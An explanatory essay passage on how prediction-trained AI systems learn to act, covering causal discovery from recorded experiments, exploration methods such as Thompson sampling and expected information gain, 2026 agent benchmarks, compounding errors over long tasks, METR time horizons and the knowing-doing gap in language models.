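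In the training episodes, D never affected E. In the test episodes, D was the best variable to change to increase E, or lay on the path from the best variable to E. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's far better than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

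The result doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the expert with the boxes already knew where the prize was, while the expert with the five variables had to learn by experiment. The recordings therefore contained everything that guided the second expert's choices, and the agent could gather the same information by copying the expert's procedure.

Three conditions mattered for the agent's success:

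- The recordings included the expert's interventions and their results.
- The training data covered a range of different causal systems.
- The agent could intervene for itself during the test. Watching was not enough.

In a harder task, an agent had to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It learned much better when it also had to predict verbal explanations of what each experiment had shown.

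Lampinen and colleagues then gave a written version of this task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which, for example, only colour or shape mattered. The model could also solve new cases in which texture mattered, but only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the familiar features, so this result shows what the model could do with a carefully chosen prompt.

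All these tasks were small, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents with some active training will usually learn more robust strategies. Bengio and colleagues propose training Scientist AI on a fixed dataset to forecast the consequences of candidate actions. It would likewise depend on recorded interventions or sound causal assumptions.

### How current models do

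Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can work out causes from misleading data when they are allowed to experiment. The models in both have had training beyond predicting text, so the results measure what current systems can do, not what passive data alone can teach.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) asked 30 models to design drones that would survive a mission. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives the drone away to the enemy, so most drones that return have damaged antennas. The models see damage only on the survivors, and a natural but wrong response is to strengthen the antenna. Each model could test up to 200 drones before submitting a final design.

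The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68%. The best possible designs reach 78–85%, depending on the scenario, and leaving the original design unchanged gives 49%. When the researchers removed the bias towards survivors from the data, the models' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. More reasoning effort did not consistently help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard setting and 65.4% at its highest.

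In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on two kinds of task. In the first, the question specifies which cause and effect to examine, and the model can request data and interventions to answer it. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the basic questions right in at least one set-up.

In the second kind of task, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has fallen, and the model has 15 experiments to find a repair using about 25 controls. To pass, it must explain the cause and recover at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best at the first kind of task, passed in less than 4%.

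In some of these cases, as in the treatment example, the records suggest moving a control in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 56% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38%, though the two GPT figures come from only six cases, each run three times. The benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random, so a model can't rely on training data about real greenhouses.

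Once a model had tried a repair that worked, it recommended it 95% of the time. Finding one within 15 experiments was harder. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working repair in 51% of all cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra.

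## Can a predictor find out what it does not know?

The models in *ACED* each had 15 experiments and often used them badly, but a predictor trained on a fixed dataset has none. Training lowers its average log score over records that other people chose to collect, and that average does not depend on what different records might have contained. If the records leave a question open, training gives the predictor no way to answer it and thereby improve its score.

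Suppose a ferry company makes one trip a day and can choose between two routes. The old route always earns €500. Nobody has tried the new route, but records of similar routes suggest a 1/3 chance that it will always earn €900 and a 2/3 chance that it will always earn €100. The new route's expected earnings are about €370 a day, so a company that considers only the next trip stays on the old route and earns €50,000 over 100 days.

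Trying the new route for one day would have lowered the company's expected earnings that day by 0.13 but raised its expected total over the 100 days by 13, to about 63. If the new route earned 0.9 a day, the company would have kept using it and made 90. If it earned 0.1, the company would have returned to the old route for the other 99 days and made 49.6.

In general, a trial that turns out badly loses 0.4 once, while one that turns out well gains 0.4 a day for n days. A trial is therefore worthwhile when p, the probability that the new route is the good one, is greater than 1/(n + 1). If p is 1/3, three days are enough to justify the trial.

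If the predictor chose the route solely to minimise its log score, it would stay on the old route too. It can forecast the old route's earnings with certainty and no penalty, but its first forecast for the new route has an expected penalty of 0.64.

### Accurate only about the data it receives

Bayesian predictors have strong guarantees of accuracy. If a predictor gives the true theory a prior probability of w and forecasts by averaging over all its theories, the probability it assigns to any sequence of data is at least w times the probability under the true theory. Its total log-score penalty therefore exceeds the true theory's by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. If w is 1/1,000, the total excess is at most 6.9, so the average excess per forecast shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

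Blackwell and Dubins (1962), in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, proved the stronger result that if the predictor gives some probability to everything that can happen, its forecasts for the whole future of the data almost surely converge to the true probabilities.

These guarantees cover only the kind of data the predictor receives. In Hutter's framework, the corresponding result is on-policy convergence. If an agent keeps following one policy, its forecasts of the policy's consequences and its estimate of the policy's value become accurate, but its forecasts for actions it never takes can stay wrong. The short-sighted ferry company correctly predicts earnings of 0.5 every day, but after a century it still gives the new route a 1/3 chance of being better.

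A company that plans ahead can get stuck in the same way. If it plans 100 days ahead and starts with a probability below 1/101 that the new route is good, it will calculate that the route is not worth trying. It then never collects the evidence that could correct that probability.

### Why exploration needs a posterior

The far-sighted company's predictions still gave it everything it needed to value the trial, except the worth of the earnings. The company had to know both that the new route's expected earnings were 0.37 and that its earnings would be the same every day. If they were instead 0.9 on a random third of days and 0.1 on the rest, the forecast for tomorrow would be identical, but a trial would reveal nothing useful, and the company should stay on the old route.

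The difference shows up in forecasts for several days. If earnings never change, a day at 0.9 means the next day will also be 0.9. If they vary at random from day to day, the chance of 0.9 on the next day is still 1/3. A posterior over action-conditioned theories captures this difference, as long as the system does not treat its own choice of route as evidence about the route.

In principle, a planner can use the posterior to explore optimally. It treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state and applies the Bellman equation, so the value of trying an action includes the better decisions that the result makes possible later. AIXI plans this way, but the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly that practical agents need approximations.

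Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is one of the simplest:

1. Draw one theory at random, according to its posterior probability.
2. Take the action that would be best if that theory were true.
3. Observe the result, update the posterior and start again.

Until its first trial, a ferry company using this method has a 1/3 chance each day of drawing the theory that favours the new route. On average, it therefore first tries the route on the third day, and it knows the answer from then on.

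| How the company chooses | Total if the new route earns 0.9 | Total if it earns 0.1 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected earnings tomorrow | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One trial on the first day | 90 | 49.6 | 63.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 89.2 | 49.6 | 62.8 |
| Knows the answer in advance | 90 | 50 | 63.3 |

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning extends this method to tasks with many steps. The agent draws a complete world model, including rewards, from its posterior and works backwards through the model to find the best policy. It uses that policy for a whole episode, then updates the posterior and draws again.

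Keeping the same model for the whole episode matters. Suppose a reward lies 20 steps to the left or 20 steps to the right, with equal probability. An agent that kept its first draw would walk straight to the reward half the time, while one that drew a new model at every step would do so about once in a million attempts.

Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that this method's expected regret after T steps is at most of the order

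H S √(A T),

leaving out logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The limit on average regret per step falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as much experience.

The bound is an average over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so it may not hold if the prior is badly wrong. The agent also restarts in each episode, unlike in Hutter's two-button example, where one wrong press loses all later reward. And it must compute the best policy for every model it draws, which is often infeasible when there are too many states to list.

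Thompson sampling also misses actions that are useful only for the information they provide. Suppose a prize lies behind one of 100 doors, and the agent can spend one turn reading a map that shows which door it is. Under every theory about where the prize is, the best action is to open a particular door, so the agent never reads the map. It opens about 50 doors on average before it finds the prize.

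### Measuring what a test would reveal

Expected information gain, which Dennis Lindley (1956) proposed in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, gives the map the credit it deserves. It uses entropy, the expected log-score penalty of an honest forecast, to measure uncertainty. To calculate the gain from a possible test:

1. Find the probability of each result under each theory.
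2. Average these probabilities over the posterior to get an overall forecast, and calculate its entropy.
3. Calculate the entropy of each theory's own forecast, and average these over the posterior.
4. Subtract the average in step 3 from the entropy in step 2.

The subtraction removes uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the right theory. The map has an expected gain of 4.6, compared with 0.06 for opening the first door. If every theory agrees that a coin is fair, tossing it has an expected gain of zero, even though the result is uncertain. The ferry company's new route has an expected gain of 0.64, which equals the expected penalty that would have deterred a system trying to minimise its log score.

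When deciding whether a test is worth doing, an agent with a task needs to consider how the result could change its decisions, as well as how much information it would gain. If the new route earned either 0.4 or 0.1, a trial would be just as informative, but the company would return to the old route whatever the result.

### Designing experiments without an agent

A predictor that pursues no goals can supply every quantity needed to calculate information gain, because each is a forecast or is derived from one. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that people can turn the probabilistic predictions of their proposed Scientist AI into experimental designs, and that scientific discovery therefore does not need reinforcement learning agents.

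Suppose a chemist has two equally likely theories of how a drug works. A laboratory test has a 90% chance of a positive result under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, so its expected information gain is 0.37 nats. A second test has a 50% chance of a positive result under both theories, so its expected gain is zero. The predictor can rank the tests by expected gain without favoring either theory. The chemist then checks that the top-ranked test is safe and affordable, runs it and adds the result to the data.

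This covers choosing an informative test from a list, but not reaching a state where the test is possible. To learn how a ferry handles a swell behind the islands, a captain must get there while the swell is running, with enough fuel to return. In a laboratory, people can prepare the equipment and samples. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building must do most of the preparation itself, so it needs a policy for choosing its actions.

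A sequence of experiments also takes planning. Building an instrument may reveal nothing by itself but make a highly informative measurement possible later. A method that ranks each test only by what it reveals would assign no value to building the instrument. A planner could evaluate the whole sequence, but it would then face the same search problem that makes Go hard to play well even with perfect knowledge of the rules.

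### From simple choices to unfamiliar games

Early language models explored poorly even in problems much like the ferry company's. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on choices between options with unknown chances of a reward. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was prompted to reason step by step and outside code summarised the results for each option. In the other set-ups, the models often stopped trying the best option after a few early rounds.

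*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested exploration without a reward. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules. Players can experiment for as long as they like and reset the world at any time. They then have to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a target arrangement.

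People beat all five models in every world. The trade publication PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* reports an overall human score of 0.935 out of 1. The human standard was demanding because it was the 80th-percentile score from 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. The models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

People and models explored differently. Resetting the world and waiting to see what happened made up about a quarter of people's distinct actions, but less than 7% of any model's. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as someone might when testing one change at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues found that models often held on to a rule after seeing evidence against it. They did not test whether making the models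 reset more would improve their scores.

Models from 2026 do far better on ARC-AGI-3, another test of exploration, which consists of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goals. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, people scored 100% and the best AI systems scored 0.26%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a completed level by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the player's and squaring the result. If the human takes 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI gets 1%. Actions taken to learn the rules count as much as those taken to win, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this favours careful planning over trial and error.

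In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% less than two months later. Part of this increase came from the software around the model. The standard set-up keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward, while an alternative preserves its earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest scores with the standard set-up.

| Model | Highest listed score | Score with the standard set-up |
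|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 100% | 70.3% |

An agent gains little from an experiment if it loses track of what it learned. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. GPT-6 Astra went further in organising what it learned. It wrote the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

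### Using a world model to set up experiments

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that makes this process explicit. A language model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The scaffold checks the program against everything that has happened so far and reports any mismatches for the model to fix. It can then search inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a chosen situation, such as the end of the level or a position where the agent can test a rule it is unsure about. A ranked list of experiments lacks the second kind of plan. As the agent carries out a plan, the scaffold stops it at the first wrong prediction.

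On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with its usual coding tools and 99.2% with the Schema scaffold. Zeng and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games with parts of the scaffold removed.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking against past observations | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
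| No stopping after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

In one level, the version without search had a program that correctly reproduced all 252 recorded transitions, but the agent needed 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the complete system. In another, the agent without the stopping rule assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy.

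Schema also helped when wrong guesses were penalized. *DiG-bench* (2026) contains 70 text games that hide their rules and objectives. In one of them, a player can ask whether chosen strings fit a hidden rule, but loses a life for each wrong answer in a later quiz. On the 21 public games, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 and lost 96 lives with the basic scaffold. With Schema, it won 19 and lost 34 lives. Zeng and colleagues found that the model with Schema used more queries to separate competing explanations before answering. At maximum effort, the gap narrowed to 19 wins with the basic scaffold and 21 with Schema.

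The benefit continued in a much larger environment, a maze with 256 rooms and 100 gems. After 10,000 actions, GPT-6 Astra had visited 95 rooms both with Schema and with its ordinary coding tools. Over the next 10,000, it found 38 more rooms with Schema and 18 without it. With Schema, it eventually collected 33 gems, compared with a median of 29 for the 50 best human players on the leaderboard.

### Exploration is still unreliable

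*ExplorationBench* (2026) separates the effect of new information from that of extra thinking. In one of its two worlds, systems must learn a programming language from a manual that is wrong in places. For example, the language silently alters whole numbers, so a command to print 100 prints 127. Each system runs programs it chooses over four rounds, then attempts 70 new tasks without access to the language.

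Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0% in its best run. Systems that had the same number of turns to reason about the faulty manual, but got no results from the language, scored between 0.5% and 11.0%.

The benchmark also had systems replay their own best run, receiving the programs and results from that run instead of choosing programs themselves. Nine of the ten systems were less accurate in the replay. But each system's original score was the best of three runs, while the replay was run only once, so luck may explain some of the drop.

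Results varied widely between runs. Kimi K3 scored 79.0% in its best run and 5.7% in its worst. In six of the 30 runs, the final score was at least three points below an earlier one, so further exploration did not always help. Even when a system had correctly stated every rule a task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time.

Results are similarly uneven when models play a game repeatedly. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score across 20 games, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved more with experience. Qwen tested its understanding of the hidden rules and revised it when a prediction failed. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on a menu and ignored the results. Epoch AI let GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes,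 but none of them improved.

All these systems have had training beyond prediction, but such training does not always make a model explore better. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning in an unfamiliar environment could slightly raise a model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt while sharply lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in several. After the training, the model tried a narrower range of approaches.

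First training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict the environment raised its success rate in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 25.6% to 59.8%. The improvement depended on the model's own play producing data that covered enough of the environment, so the policy that collected the data already had to explore fairly well.

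## How do errors grow over a long task?

An agent that has learned how its environment works can still fail at a long task, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a ferry's autopilot makes 100 steering decisions on each crossing, and any wrong decision runs the ferry aground. If each decision is right 99% of the time, the ferry completes 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its crossings, or 37%. At 99.9% per decision, it completes 90%.

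If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, its chance of succeeding at all t steps is pᵗ, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Yann LeCun made this kind of argument against language models in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a system complete tasks ten times as long.

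The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the agent never recovers from one. Suppose instead that the autopilot errs only when it loads a faulty chart, which happens on one crossing in 100 and makes every decision on that crossing wrong. On average, 99% of decisions are still right, but now 99% of crossings succeed. If the errors are independent but the crew corrects nine in ten of them in time, 90% of crossings succeed. The formula can also be too optimistic. If the error rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% during the crossing, only about 13% succeed.

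### What a small error in a world model can cost

A planner that imagines a long future faces a similar problem, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, limits how far this can mislead the planner about the value of a policy. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let g be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps away counts for gᵗ of its face value. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − g). If the model's one-step probabilities are never off by more than e in total variation, its estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most

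g × e / (1 − g)².

One wrong prediction can change the expected value of what follows by at most e/(1 − g), since that value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g). The model can make such an error at every step, and summing the discounted effects of these errors gives the second factor of 1/(1 − g).

With g = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If e is 0.01, the bound is 99, so it guarantees almost nothing. If e is 0.0001, the bound is about 1. A planner that picks the policy with the highest value in the model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

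Errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose the model predicts that a ferry will earn 1 at every step, for a total of 100, but at each step there is a 1% chance that it runs aground and earns nothing from then on. Its true value is about 50. (The lemma allows an error of 99 because its simple proof counts the loss from running aground repeatedly.) If the 1% risk were only of missing a single payment, the model would be just as inaccurate at each step but would overestimate the total by only about 1. The bound has to cover permanent losses that all bias the estimate in the same direction, whereas many real errors are temporary or partly cancel out.

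The lemma also requires the one-step error to stay below e in every state the policy reaches, which a learned predictor may not achieve during planning. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on single steps has received only real observations as input, but must use its own imperfect forecasts to predict further ahead. They therefore fed their robot predictors' outputs back in as inputs during training. With V-JEPA 2.1, training on five steps was enough for the predictor to rank an expert's actions reliably in 30-step rollouts, and longer training added little. With VideoMAEv2, this kind of training did not extend the range over which the model could guide a short-sighted planner.

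### Drifting away from the expert

A policy that imitates an expert can run into trouble without predicting any future states. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell consider an imitator that chooses a different action from the expert with probability e, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Over T steps, each costing at most 1, they prove that the imitator's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

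T² × e.

If an imitator has an error rate of e per step on a task of T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most T × e. A mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T² × e. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that bound is 100, which is every step in the task.

A single mistake can do this much damage because it can lead to situations that the training data hardly covers. A good captain keeps to the middle of the channel, so recordings of the captain contain few examples of steering back from its edge. If an autopilot trained on them drifts a few metres to one side, it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Its error rate on the captain's recordings does not measure this risk.

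In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The autopilot steers while the captain notes what the right action would have been at each moment. The trainers add these notes to the data, retrain the autopilot and repeat. The data then cover the situations the autopilot gets into, including the edge of the channel. The number of extra steps off course is then roughly u × T × e, where e is the error rate in those situations and u is the most steps off course that one mistake would add if the captain took over straight afterwards. If the captain could always get back on course within three steps, u is at most 3, and the bound for 100 steps at a 1% error rate falls from 100 to about 3. If a mistake can put the ferry aground, u may be as large as 100, and the improvement disappears. DAgger also takes a lot of the expert's time and requires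 someone to let a flawed autopilot steer.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that imitation from recordings alone can do much better than T² × e suggests. They study imitators trained with the log score on whole episodes. In the simplest case, the expert follows one fixed rule throughout, and that rule is among N candidates the imitator could learn. After n recorded episodes, the imitator's expected loss is at most of the order

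R × ln(N) / n,

where R is the largest total reward an episode can bring. The number of steps doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidate rules and 700 recorded crossings, ln(N)/n is about 1%, whether a crossing takes 100 steps or 1,000. A longer crossing offers more chances to go wrong, but each recording of one also contains more decisions that can expose a wrong rule.

If the only reward is 1 for arriving safely, R is 1 and the loss does not depend on T. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, still much more slowly than its square. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result, because more decisions per recording mean a lower error rate e per decision. Foster, Block and Misra prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate rules, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this in general.

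Their result depends on the imitator being able to learn the expert's rule. In Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog, the imitator cannot learn the rule because it lacks the expert's knowledge.

Robot designers often reduce the number of separate decisions. Hou and colleagues write that many robot policies now predict several future actions at once, as a chunk, partly to limit compounding errors. But a robot that carries out a long chunk without using new observations reacts later to unexpected events.

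### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how reliably language models carry out a long task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models in the first experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. The models got worse as the task went on, even when the researchers judged each addition by itself and ignored earlier errors in the total.

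To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too.

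Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning may be a consequence of good prediction. A transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, so a system that has learned to continue text in the most likely way would tend to produce one. If they are right, better prediction of text would not remove the problem and could make it worse. But the models they tested also had training beyond prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in a model trained only to predict text.

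Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have directed the models toward correct answers instead of likely continuations. Their reasoning rarely referred to earlier answers, so they may instead have worked out each turn afresh. Hiding old turns from a model without such reasoning also helped, though this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

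Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. When they had to answer immediately, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it made about one error every 10,000 steps.

Adding numbers leaves out most of what makes real tasks hard, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that errors caused by earlier errors contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because identifying the wrong step in a failed attempt is often a matter of opinion.

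### How long a task can agents complete?

The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. Agents attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually six times each, and software scores the results. Skilled professionals attempt most of the same tasks, and METR uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

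METR's results also depart from the simple formula, in which every step carries the same independent risk of failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the formula held, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. Much of the difficulty must come from particular things the agent couldn't do, however short the task.

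In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-4's horizon was four minutes, so a 40-hour week would be a 600-fold increase.

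The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's earlier tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as those taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

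The longest horizons are the least certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set behind that estimate had few long tasks, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

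Horizons on everyday work appear to be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper's numbers imply 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An 80% standard is strict for this work, because no agent can meet it at any task length if more than a fifth of the jobs employees hand over are impossible or badly specified. Results look better at a lower standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

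### Catching errors before they add up

A week of programming involves far more than 100 decisions, so agents that complete such tasks must be correcting many of their mistakes. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The agent doesn't need to get every step right, because it can run the program, see that it fails and try something else.

An agent that checks its own work without such feedback gains less. Suppose the autopilot with 99% reliability has a checking routine that repairs nine in ten of its errors but also spoils 1% of its correct decisions. Its error rate would be about 1.1%, slightly worse than the 1% without checking. Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they told models to recheck the running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled up their memory and their performance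 collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

Replanning is a more dependable form of correction because each new observation replaces the predicted state, along with any error that has built up in it. It doesn't correct a score that rewards the wrong movements, however. In Alrasheed and colleagues' robot tasks with distant goals, a planner that predicted only five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes when it never observed the results of its actions and in 30% when it did. The gain was larger in Zhang and Li's maze, where replanning raised success from 77% to 91%.

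Training can also teach an agent to recover from errors if it gets a reliable signal of whether the whole task succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. In one of METR's new tasks, models design an evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. A weak design may come from one bad idea at the start rather than accumulated small errors, but in either case the agent has no failing test to prompt a revision.

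## How much further training turns a predictor into a competent agent?

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an agent is to describe a situation to it, ask what to do next and carry out the answer. Developers can also train the predictor further, either by having it imitate skilled behaviour or by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. How much training a competent agent needs is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to answer with experiments on language and video models.

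### Knowing the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 language models play a text game with a row of buttons. Each button gave a random reward around its own fixed average, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could. With ten buttons, the versions with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters tried only about 65% of them, even when they reasoned before each press. They soon settled on the best button they had found, although one they never tried might have been better.

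The researchers tested whether the largest model lacked the knowledge to do better by telling it to follow a standard rule called upper confidence bound (UCB). The rule scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with each press of that button, and picks the button with the highest score. At each step, the model had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them.

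Schmied and colleagues counted the model as "knowing" what to do if its calculation ranked the right button first, and as "doing" it if it then pressed that button. The calculation was right 87% of the time. When it was right, the model pressed the button ranked first in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). These two choices differ only when the model has never pressed the button ranked first, so most of the failures were failures to explore. Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for this mismatch between what a model can work out and what it does.

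Requiring the model to try every button once at the start removed much of the problem. The 27-billion-parameter version then almost matched UCB without further training.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models, which had 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed a button, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that earned more. After 30,000 updates, both models had lower regret, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. Adding a bonus for untried buttons during training raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. At tic-tac-toe, the smaller model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win every time. This is good evidence that the training improved decisions, but weaker evidence about the knowing-doing gap, because the researchers had measured that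 gap on the largest model.

Imitation worked even better. After training on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, a model performed about as well as the rule. The model was still being trained to predict, since it learned to predict the next action in a record. But the UCB rule explored well and, unlike the expert who already knew which box held the prize, relied only on results that were also available to the model.

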